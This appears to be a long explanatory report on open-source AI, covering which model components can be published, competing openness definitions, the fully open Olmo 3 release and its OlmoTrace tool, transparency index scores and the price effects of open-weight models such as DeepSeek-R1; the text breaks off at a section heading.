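# Benefits and risks of open-source AI: transparency, competition and the spectrum of openness

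## The parts of an AI model and what it means to publish each

Open-source AI, loosely defined, means any AI model that the public can download. Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China publish such models. Anthropic keeps its Claude models on its own and its partners' servers and sells access to them. Supporters of publication argue that it makes AI easier to inspect, opens the market to smaller firms and lets people adapt models to their own needs. Critics worry that people will misuse a capable model, since nobody can take it back once copies are out.

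An AI model is the final product of a long process that also produces programs, collections of text, test results and earlier versions of the model. Each of these is a component that a developer can publish or withhold separately from the rest. The debate about openness often treats a model instead as a single object that is either open or closed. *Unbundling AI Openness*, a law review article (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), traces much of the confusion to the analogy with ordinary software, where openness mostly meant access to the source code.

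### From raw text to a running service

To build a large language model, the kind behind most chatbots, a developer first gathers text, for instance from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The developer then filters this training data and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the data is published, anyone who has it can search it for a novelist's books, private addresses, or questions from an exam on which the model later did suspiciously well. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, point to LAION, an open collection of images, where outside auditors found pornography and harmful stereotypes because they could inspect it. But anyone who wants a working model must still train one on the data, and few people have the computers to train a large one. The data may also be less transparent than it seems because, as Nobel and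 colleagues note, developers often use smaller models to decide which documents to include, and outsiders often cannot examine those models.

Training code turns the data into a model. It sets up the architecture, which is the layout of the network. It then feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts each number in the network slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Other developers can use published training code to examine the method or try it on their own data, but they cannot rebuild the original model without the original data.

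Training a large model can take months, and developers save copies along the way. These intermediate checkpoints let researchers find out when an ability or a prejudice first appeared, which they can't learn from the finished model. They are of very little use to someone who only wants to use the model.

Training produces a file of weights, billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Most of the dispute over openness concerns the weights, because anyone who has them can run, copy and change the model without asking permission. Researchers also need them to study a network's inner workings. But the weights are hard to interpret. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call them a system's "most inscrutable element", since people can't tell from reading the numbers where they came from. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer withholds. A fully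 open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation.

After this first round of training, a language model only continues the text it is given. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to instructions or pairs of answers with a human judgment of which is better. Much of what users notice about a chatbot comes from this stage, including its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Meta described the fine-tuning data for its Llama 2 model as over a million human comparisons but published none of them. If it had, outsiders could have seen which behaviour its raters rewarded, and could have repeated the exercise or disputed it. They would still have known almost nothing about the text Llama 2 learned its facts from.

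Inference code runs the model by loading the weights, passing the user's text through the network and returning the output. It is useless without the weights, but an outsider who has both can test the model as well as chat with it. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a checklist from the Linux Foundation's AI community, requires enough of this code to replicate the developer's test scores, because scores depend on how the developer ran the model.

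A company that offers its model as a service adds a system prompt, filters and logs. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the service adds to whatever the user types, and it can strongly affect the model's behavior. After xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok to encourage politically incorrect claims, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" within days. Filters screen requests and answers, and logs record how people use the service. Publishing the system prompt lets outsiders read and copy the instructions. Publishing logs would show how the model behaves in real use, which no test before release can fully predict, but it would also reveal users' conversations.

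Developers can also publish documentation. A model card describes what a model is for and where it fails, a data card (or data sheet) summarises the training data, and a technical report or research paper explains the method. Documentation also includes evaluation results. A table of scores lets readers compare models if they trust the developer. If the developer also publishes the test questions and scoring code, readers can rerun the tests. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse sharply criticise "release by blogpost", in which a company announces a model with impressive scores but no documentation that would let a scientist check them.

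Every published component should also carry a licence, the legal text that sets out what others may do with it. The licences for code are old and well understood. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow nearly anything as long as the notices stay attached. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. Many companies write their own licences for weights. Meta's Llama licences restrict how people may use the models, and its Muse Spark Open weights, released on 15 October 2026, carry commercial restrictions, as a forum post in EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026) records. The Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, forbids a list of harmful uses. None of these licences for weights counts as open by the usual standards of open-source software.

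Whether copyright covers model weights at all is an open legal question. *The Model Openness Framework* argues that weights are data, so a software licence suits them poorly and an open-data licence would be safer for the people who rely on it.

### Ladders, checklists and a disputed definition

Because a model has so many parts, people have looked for ways to describe how open a release is. The simplest is a single scale. One such scale, in circulation since 2023, has six levels, from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged release, a hosted model that people use on a website, access through an API (an interface through which other programs send requests), downloadable, and fully open. This is useful for describing how much control over a model a developer has given up, but it does little to distinguish a developer who publishes the weights and hides the data from one who does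 roughly the reverse.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, two language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, replaced the ladder with a scorecard of 14 dimensions. Five cover availability: source code, the data and weights of the base model, and the data and weights of the fine-tuned version. Six cover documentation, from commented code to a peer-reviewed paper. The other three are the licence, an API and a packaged release. A model gets a full point, half a point or nothing on each dimension, with a link to the evidence. They scored 40 text generators whose makers called them open. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, came near the top, as did BloomZ, from BigScience, a large research collaboration. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral were all in the lower ranks. Roughly the bottom third of the list offered weights and not much more, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse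 call open-washing when the maker describes the model as open source. They have since expanded the survey into the European Open Source AI Index, partly because most people want advice on which model to use, not an enormous table (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025).

*The Model Openness Framework* uses a similar list, with 17 components, but sorts releases into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, together with the test data. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and the intermediate checkpoints. A component whose licence restricts use counts as missing, and a release whose weights have such a licence does not qualify for any class. The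 training datasets are an exception, since Class I accepts them under any licence or none.

The Open Source Initiative, which keeps the recognised list of open-source software licences, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It sets out the strict sense of the term open-source AI. People must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must provide the "preferred form" for making changes, which consists of the parameters (the weights), the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". In it, the developer must explain where all the data came from, how it was selected and processed, and where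 to get any that is public or for sale.

The Open Source AI Definition requires a description of the training data but not the data itself, a choice that is still disputed. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected within days. He argued in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process of building a system without access to its training set. The security technologist Bruce Schneier went further in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, arguing that a neural network's training data is its source code, which would make the definition absurd. In its slides for the developers' conference FOSDEM, the Free Software Foundation similarly holds that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a system from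 scratch.

In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative replies that programmers change software by editing its source, but hardly anyone changes a model by editing the training data and starting over. People take the weights and train them further. Volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the code for training and data processing more useful for modification than the data itself. The Initiative also divides data into four classes. Developers must share any data that others may copy and reshare, a requirement that goes beyond the wording of the definition. For data that is public to read, and for data that people can obtain, perhaps for a fee, they must give a full account of where to find it. For data that nobody may pass on, such as patients' records, they must provide a detailed description. The Initiative argues that a stricter rule would confine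 open-source AI to a tiny niche. An article on All Things Open adds the legal reason that European copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not republish them.

Both sides have a point, because they have different freedoms in mind. The Initiative is surely right about the freedom to modify, since fine-tuning needs the weights and some code, and people have adapted thousands of models whose original data they never saw. The critics have a much stronger case about the freedom to study. Nobody can search a description of the training data for a particular sentence, or use it to find a poisoned document that its author did not know about. Building an "equivalent" system from the description will not settle whether the original had a given flaw. The sides are also closer on hard cases than the tone of the debate suggests. According to FOSS Force (2025), the Free Software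 Foundation accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold medical data and that using such a system could be excusable, although it refuses to call the system free.

The definition did not favor large companies when the Initiative tested it on real models. OLMo passed, as did Google's T5, two models from the LLM360 project, and Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Two early critics of the definition, Amanda Brock of the industry body OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source for software, had not changed their minds when FOSS Force (2025) went back to them a year later.

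Governments have since tried to agree on terms. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) approved a typology with four tiers. "Weights Available AI" comes with weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI" provides the same under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, or a description of the data where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the data without exception. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the typology, acknowledges that the "Open Source AI" tier is narrower than its own definition. Critics of that 2024 definition never got it withdrawn, but the top tier gives their stricter standard a separate category. The typology is not binding, and laws define open-source AI in their own ways.

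### Why one scale is not enough

Nobel and colleagues use the term "differential openness" instead of giving a total score. They divide an AI system into seven layers: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, and the people who do the work, including low-paid contractors in Kenya or India who rate answers. An appendix scores ten well-known models, as of August 2025, on seven technical components. Six of the ten had public weights. Only Nvidia's Nemotron had any public training data, and none had public operating logs.

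The table below compares three models from that appendix with OLMo, the fully open case. The OLMo column draws on the survey by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse and on the Open Source Initiative's trial run. All four models are now old, but developers still follow the same pattern in what they publish.

| Component | OLMo: fully open | DeepSeek-R1: open weights, permissive licence | Llama 4: open weights, restrictive licence | Claude 4: closed |
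|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Training code | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Architecture | Published | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Weights | Published, open terms | Published, permissive licence | Published, restrictive licence | Withheld |
| Inference code | Published, open licence | Published, permissive licence | Published, permissive licence | Withheld |
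| Operating logs | Not scored | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

Read from left to right, the columns do appear to run from most to least open, but the steps are uneven. The first and second columns differ greatly, because outsiders can trace OLMo and its successor Olmo 3 back to their sources but cannot do the same with DeepSeek-R1. The only difference between the second and third columns is legal. Even in the closed column, Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chatbot, while OpenAI and Google keep theirs private.

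This order depends on which models are compared, however, and BloomZ does not fit it. BigScience documented BloomZ's training data in great detail and released the code for training and fine-tuning, but it put the weights under a RAIL licence, which forbids certain uses. DeepSeek withheld R1's data and training code but released the weights under the MIT licence, which forbids almost nothing. A historian who wants to know what went into a model will therefore find BloomZ far more open, while a company lawyer will prefer R1 because of its licence.

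Existing openness scales rank the same models differently. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's scorecard ranks BloomZ near the top, far above models that offer only weights. The G7 typology puts BloomZ in its lowest tier, "Weights Available AI", because of its licence, and puts R1 one tier higher. BloomZ also fails to qualify for any class of the Model Openness Framework, although a model could qualify with permissively licensed weights, the architecture and limited documentation.

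Better measurement would not settle which of two models is more open, because the ranking can depend on how the components are weighted. Suppose BloomZ scores 1 for training data, 1 for training code and ½ for the licence on its weights, while R1 scores 0, 0 and 1. Let *w* be the licence's share of the total score, with the rest split equally between data and code. BloomZ then scores 1 − *w*/2 and R1 scores *w*, so BloomZ leads when *w* is below two thirds and R1 leads when it is above. Nothing about either model determines *w*. The person scoring chooses it according to what they want to do, and the total score hides that choice. One release is more open than another without qualification only if it is at least as open on every component and more open on at least one. Many pairs of releases do not meet that condition.

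### Available is not the same as usable

All of these schemes record what a developer has released. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that release is only the starting point, and that benefits and harms depend on who can actually use what was released. It divides access into three parts. Resourcing is the money and hardware that a component requires. Technical usability covers skill, interfaces and tools. Utility is whether the model is useful to a particular person, for example in their language.

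Their hardware figures use early 2025 prices. Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips in a compressed form, or twelve at full precision with the longest inputs. At about $25,000 a chip, that is $200,000 to $300,000, not including the servers. DeepSeek-V3 needed eight of the newer H200 chips, which cost about $256,000. DeepSeek sold the use of the same model at $1.10 per million tokens of output, so a buyer would have to generate about 230 billion tokens before the chips cost less than paying DeepSeek, even before electricity. Most people who use a free model of this size therefore rely on other companies to run it.

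Customers still have a choice of companies, which a closed model usually does not offer to the same degree. They can also reduce costs by renting chips by the hour. Developers can reduce costs by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation) or by training one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another (distillation). The smaller distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer, with some loss of ability.

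In some respects a closed model is more accessible than a downloadable one. People can use it through a website without technical skill, often for free up to a limit, and the company pays for hosting. This also makes misuse easier for people who aren't good with computers. The number of downloadable models is therefore a poor measure of how many people can do good or harm with them. A small model that runs on a laptop may reach many more people than a giant one with the same licence.

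### What a developer cannot take back

For most components, the difference between publishing and withholding is one of degree, but publishing the weights causes a sharp loss of control. A company that runs its model as a service can require users to identify themselves, limit how much they generate, watch for abuse and close accounts. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can quickly change the model or switch it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies. As Solaiman and colleagues point out, it can remove the files from its own site and ask hosting platforms to do the same. This makes the model harder to find but doesn't delete the copies people already have. Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, while a company that withholds them can still publish them later.

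Developers use two kinds of safeguards against misuse. The first is built into the weights through fine-tuning, which teaches a model to refuse certain requests, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the refusals. The second runs on the developer's servers and is not included in the download. It consists of filters that check requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and account bans. People who run a published model on a private machine can add their own filters, and many businesses do, but an attacker has no reason to.

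The safeguards contained in the published weights are easier to remove. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and users can undo this with more fine-tuning. Users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident while training a model for a harmless purpose. This can also happen to closed models if the company lets customers fine-tune them, but the company still controls the service and can shut the customer's account. A restrictive licence is no substitute for these safeguards, because it gives the developer grounds to sue only users it can identify, which may deter a business but is unlikely to deter a criminal.

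A developer permanently loses control of a model once others hold copies of it. This alarms critics, but it also has benefits that the safety debate tends to overlook. Many research teams built studies on OpenAI's davinci models, and when OpenAI retired them, other scientists could no longer repeat the work. A hospital or ministry that holds its own copy of a model knows that no supplier can withdraw or quietly alter it, and that it will behave next year as it does today. The institution also doesn't need to send its patients' or citizens' data to anyone.

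### Four claims about openness

The case for publishing AI models rests on four claims, each of which depends on different components. The first is that publication improves transparency, because outsiders can check what a developer says about a model and find what the developer missed. Publishing the weights allows some of this, since anyone can then test the model freely, but tracing where a behaviour came from requires the data, the training code and perhaps the checkpoints.

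The competition argument for publishing models is that it lowers prices and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. This depends mainly on published weights, a licence that allows commercial use, and accessible hardware. It also depends on the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match what a closed one can already do. Nobel and colleagues warn that openness can also benefit large companies when they give models away to draw developers into their own ecosystems.

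Adaptability is the most concrete of the four. People the original developer did not have in mind, such as speakers of a language with few speakers, can modify a published model to suit their needs. They need the weights, permission to modify them and some data of their own, but generally not the original training set.

Supporters and critics of open models directly contradict each other on safety. Supporters expect more people to find flaws and defenders to have better tools, while critics expect attackers to have those tools too, permanently and without filters. Showing that a published model can do something harmful doesn't settle the disagreement, because people may already be able to do the same thing with a search engine or an older model. The relevant comparison is between the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already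 allow, and the protection that the release makes possible.

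## Olmo 3: what outsiders can check when everything is published

The best test of the transparency claim is a model whose developer published almost everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released the language model Olmo 3 in November 2025. Its announcement, *Olmo 3*, promises access to the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, dataset and checkpoint in the model's development. Few developers release this much. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

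### What Ai2 published

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2 trained a base model of each size on general text and then made several versions from it. "Think" writes out its reasoning before it answers, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" is for research on reinforcement learning. After the launch, Ai2 trained the larger Think model for another 21 days and released the result in December 2025 as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

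*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what came with the models. The right-hand column below shows what an outsider can do with each part.

| Component | What Ai2 published | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Main training data | The mix of about 6 trillion tokens, and the pool of 9 trillion from which Ai2 selected it | Whether a text was in the data, and what Ai2 left out |
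| Later training data | 100 billion tokens chosen to improve maths, code and general knowledge, plus a set of long documents | Whether test questions slipped in late in training |
| Fine-tuning data | The example answers, preference pairs and practice problems | Which behaviour Ai2 rewarded |
| Checkpoints | All intermediate ones, and the final model of each stage | When an ability or a fault first appeared |
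| Code and logs | Programs for cleaning the data and training the model, with records of the training runs | Whether the method works as Ai2 describes it |
| Tests | The test suite, and a tool for finding test questions in training data | Whether the scores hold up |

Ettinger and colleagues also report that training took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. These figures cover one run of the final recipe for the 32B Think model and exclude the experiments that led up to it.

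### How OlmoTrace links an answer to the training text

Nobody can read 6 trillion tokens, so outsiders need a way to search the published data. Ai2 built OlmoTrace, a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works on OLMo 2, the previous generation, whose training data contained 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

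*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, illustrates the method with an answer about the singer Celine Dion. OlmoTrace splits the answer into tokens and, starting at each word, finds the longest run of tokens that appears anywhere in the training data. It then discards any run that lies inside a longer one, and trims runs that would break a word or cross the end of a sentence. This leaves fragments such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". If any document had contained those two fragments in a row, the tool would have returned them as one. The model therefore did not copy the whole sentence from a single document, although every piece of it was in the data.

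An answer of 458 tokens, the average in Liu and colleagues' tests, contains about 105,000 possible passages, and each could be anywhere in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. Checking every passage against every document would take far too long, so OlmoTrace uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the data in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The program finds where a passage would fall in that order, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary, and one of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with it. For an answer of *L* tokens and training data of *N* tokens, the work grows in proportion to *L* × log *N*, so doubling the training data adds only about one step to each lookup.

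Most of the matches are stock phrases. To find the interesting ones, OlmoTrace multiplies the frequencies of each passage's tokens and keeps the passages with the smallest products, which tend to be long and contain rare words. It keeps one passage for every twenty tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of average length. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage, merges the overlaps, and ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits the whole conversation. In 98 test conversations, finding the passages and fetching the documents took about 4.5 seconds on average. For most web documents, the user can follow a link to the original page and judge whether it is reliable.

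Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer and should not be taken as evidence that the answer is true. Even the top-ranked document is often only loosely related. GPT-4o, which the team used as a judge after checking it against a human rater, gave the top-ranked document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

OlmoTrace also misses anything the model has reworded, so a model may well have learned from a text even when OlmoTrace finds no trace of it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with changed variable names. OlmoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because each changed name breaks the match.

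### What researchers have done with the data and checkpoints

Open training data is especially useful when a good test score could come from either skill or memory. Liu and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for text matching its correct solution to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. One line of the solution, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, appears exactly in the fine-tuning data. That line counts the ways to choose four things out of ten and appears in many exercises, so the match does not prove that the model had seen the problem. Anyone who suspects it had can search the data for the problem itself.

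The same doubt affects research on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Researchers had mostly run these experiments on open-weight models with secret training data, such as Alibaba's Qwen. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which meaningless rewards raised the scores as much as real ones, and they attribute this to test questions in the earlier training data. If so, part of the apparent learning was recall of material the models had already seen. Ai2 built RL-Zero to remove this ambiguity. Ai2 first removed practice problems that overlapped with the earlier training data, then applied reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 base model in four areas (maths, code, following precise instructions, and a mixture). Other teams can repeat the experiment on a model whose training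 data they can search in full.

On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released five small models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, to help researchers study how abilities develop. All five were trained with the same recipe. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a newer version of Pythia, the 2023 family whose checkpoints many researchers used to investigate how models memorise text. The release includes 1,707 checkpoints, most of them saved every 1,000 training steps. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the average test scores of the four smaller models and used it to predict the score of the largest. The prediction came within 0.3 points of the actual score of 56.5. This suggests that experiments on smaller models can help predict how larger ones will perform, at least within this family.

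In September 2026 Ai2 reported that Goodfire, an outside company, had used the institute's code and fine-tuning data to study preference training, which shows a model better and worse answers to the same request. Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested fixes that preserved the other gains from training. This comes closer than word matching to finding a cause, because researchers can edit the examples, repeat the training and see whether the behaviour goes away. However, the account comes from Ai2, which has an interest in showing that its openness is useful.

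Researchers who control the training data can also test whether removing some of it makes a model safer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers removed text related to biological weapons from the data before training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues say such results are hard to compare because developers often don't report in their model cards how much data they filtered.

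### What weights alone leave out

Outsiders with only a model's weights can still test it freely and study its inner workings. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

But the weights don't show whether the developer's own tests were fair or how people use the model. Publishing them can even make that use less transparent. A company that hosts its model can report on its logs, as Anthropic did when it published findings from a million conversations with Claude. Once people run their own copies of a model, even one with published data like Olmo 3, nobody has such records. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to study the risks or weigh them against the benefits.

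### Do companies that publish weights disclose more?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 items of information they could make public. Thirty-four cover how the company built its main model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies but left out non-profits, so Ai2 has no score.

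The five companies with open-weight models averaged 50 and the eight with closed models about 35. Companies that publish weights therefore disclosed more on average, but much of the difference comes from IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the history of the index. The other four averaged 39. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, scored 66, while DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26), which Wan and colleagues consider the most prominent open-weight developers of 2025, all scored below the average for closed developers.

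The companies also differ in what they disclose. The table shows the share of available points that six of them earned on four topics.

| Topic | IBM (open weights) | DeepSeek (open weights) | Meta (open weights) | Anthropic (closed) | OpenAI (closed) | Writer (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Size, make-up and availability of training data | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
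| Risks | 100% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Usage | 80% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 100% |

DeepSeek and Meta disclosed far more than Anthropic and OpenAI about the model itself, which is hard to hide once people have the weights. They disclosed less about its risks and nothing about its use. All four disclosed little about training data. Writer, which sells closed models to businesses, disclosed more than DeepSeek and Meta on three of the four topics.

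The scores partly reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic did not prepare one. Meta did, but its score still fell from 60 to 31 in a year. Part of the fall comes from stricter criteria, but Meta also explained less about the weights it continued to publish. It released Llama 4 without a technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes.

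### Landay's case for more than weights

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies published an open letter warning Washington against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. James Landay, a computer scientist who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), agreed with the sentiment but thought it missed the point. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he argues that people who download weights can run a model privately but can't see how its developer built it or why it behaves as it does. He calls releasing only the weights "open distribution" and says it doesn't make a model open.

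Landay wants releases to meet the top class of the Model Openness Framework, with code, tools and training data, though he would accept a thorough, auditable account of the data instead of the data itself. Without this level of openness, he says, researchers can't study how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, audit how fairly it represents different groups, or test new architectures at the scale where new behaviour appears. He adds that the major advances behind today's models, such as the transformer architecture, came from published research that others could examine and build on. He also wants universities to build leading systems, because they can work on longer timelines than companies and on questions that bring in no revenue.

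His point about cultural assumptions is convincing, since outsiders can't trace a bias to its source without the data. The historical argument is weaker support for publishing everything, because people could build on the transformer from research papers without needing the original training data. Testing architectures at scale depends more on computing power than on anything a developer could release. A university with all of Olmo 3's files would still need millions of dollars for a training run of that size.

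### Objections to the transparency argument

Some critics reply that someone with every file of Olmo 3 still can't say why it gave a particular answer. Some methods estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, but Liu and colleagues think they need too much computation to use on trillions of tokens, which is why OlmoTrace matches words instead. Casper and colleagues add that researchers still have no theory that predicts which abilities will emerge from which data. The critics are right that full access doesn't explain a model's answers, but outsiders can use the data to check what a model trained on, which they can't reliably do with the weights alone.

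Few people can afford to repeat the training, and the $2.75 million for Olmo 3 understates the cost of developing a model. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its much smaller Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million, of which only $2 million went on the final run of main training. But most checks don't require a full run. OlmoTrace needs a server with 40 terabytes of fast disks but no graphics chips. Ai2 also published small samples of the training data for cheaper experiments, and the main training of its smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight chips. The hardest claim to verify is that the published data produced the published weights. A sceptic could test it by rerunning the full training, or by resuming training from one checkpoint and seeing whether the result comes close to the next.

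Copyright and privacy are a more serious problem, because publishing the data causes the harm directly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool makes copyrighted text, personal information and offensive material in the training data easier to find. A novelist can use it to look for her book, but a stalker can also use it to find someone's address. Published data is as hard to recall as published weights. Companies also have a financial reason not to disclose their data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and Wan and colleagues think that such lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data. IBM has compromised by giving outside auditors access to its training data and describing it in enough detail for others to replicate it. This arrangement would suit medical records much better than publication.

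If auditors can inspect data privately, closed developers could become transparent without publishing anything. Writer's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and still keep its weights private. For information about how people use a model, disclosure by the company that runs it is the only real option. However, voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, although doing so would reveal no obviously valuable trade secret. Laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosure about the risks of frontier models.

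Even a compulsory audit would cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask. With published data, outsiders can investigate new questions years later without relying on the developer's continued goodwill. The best policy probably differs by topic, with public data where the law allows it, audits where it doesn't, and mandatory reports on risks and use from any company that runs a model as a service.

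### How far Olmo trails the strongest models

Ai2's main results compare Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with open models of at most 70 billion weights. Olmo did better than Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which is the same size, on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9), but worse on the difficult science questions of GPQA (57.5 to 67.3) and the programming test LiveCodeBench (83.3 to 90.2). Ai2 had trained its model on about a sixth as many tokens, so this was a good result for that amount of training data.

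The strongest models are far ahead of both. Alibaba had released Qwen 3 by May 2025, so in December Ai2 had roughly matched a mid-sized model that was at least seven months old. Another year has passed since then, so a rough estimate puts Olmo 3.1 at least a year and a half behind the frontier. Mozilla puts the best open-weight models only about four months behind, but those models are also much larger. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights according to Stanford HAI, 75 times as many as the larger Olmo 3.

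Findings about Olmo may therefore not hold for the models that people worry about most. Some probably do, since developers train most language models in broadly similar stages, and a flaw in preference training at Ai2 may well exist elsewhere. But the accurate Olmicro forecast covered only a doubling in size, and the same regularity may not hold over a factor of 75. The gap is also unlikely to close soon, because companies with far larger budgets hire people with the skills to do this work. Ali Farhadi, one of the senior researchers behind Olmo 3, now leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which is building the company's own frontier models, as Foley reports in *Microsoft 2.5* (2026).

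The gap also limits what we can conclude about safety from Olmo. Ai2 could publish everything with little added risk, partly because anyone looking for a capable model to misuse could already download a stronger one. That reason would not apply to a developer at the frontier.

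## DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3: prices, rivals and market power

Olmo 3 is too far behind the strongest models to take many customers from the companies that sell them. The competition argument depends on published models that are nearly as good as the closed ones, and since 2025 the best examples have come from China. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Moonshot AI, a start-up founded in 2023, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Both releases alarmed American competitors, but their effect on prices is harder to establish.

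### Why free weights should lower prices

A company that wants to sell access to a closed model needs the developer's permission. In 2025 customers could buy access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 through five channels, including Amazon and Google, but all five charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. By contrast, anyone with enough chips could host DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, and 16 companies did. Because customers could switch to another host of the same model, competition should push the price down towards the cost of chips and electricity. New firms also benefit because they can build a product on the weights without paying to train a model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more at the frontier.

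Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tested this on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from other companies' software to the models those companies choose. Frank Nagle works at MIT and at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source. In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23, or 87% less, for open ones. Here "open" means any model with downloadable weights.

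Nagle and Yue attribute most of this gap to competition between hosts. They show that open models with more hosts tend to be cheaper, but the correlation is only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in log price. Small models are also cheaper to run and easier to host, so they would tend to have lower prices and more hosts even without competition. The 87% gap is real, and competition plausibly contributes to it, but the data don't show how much.

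### Prices after the two releases

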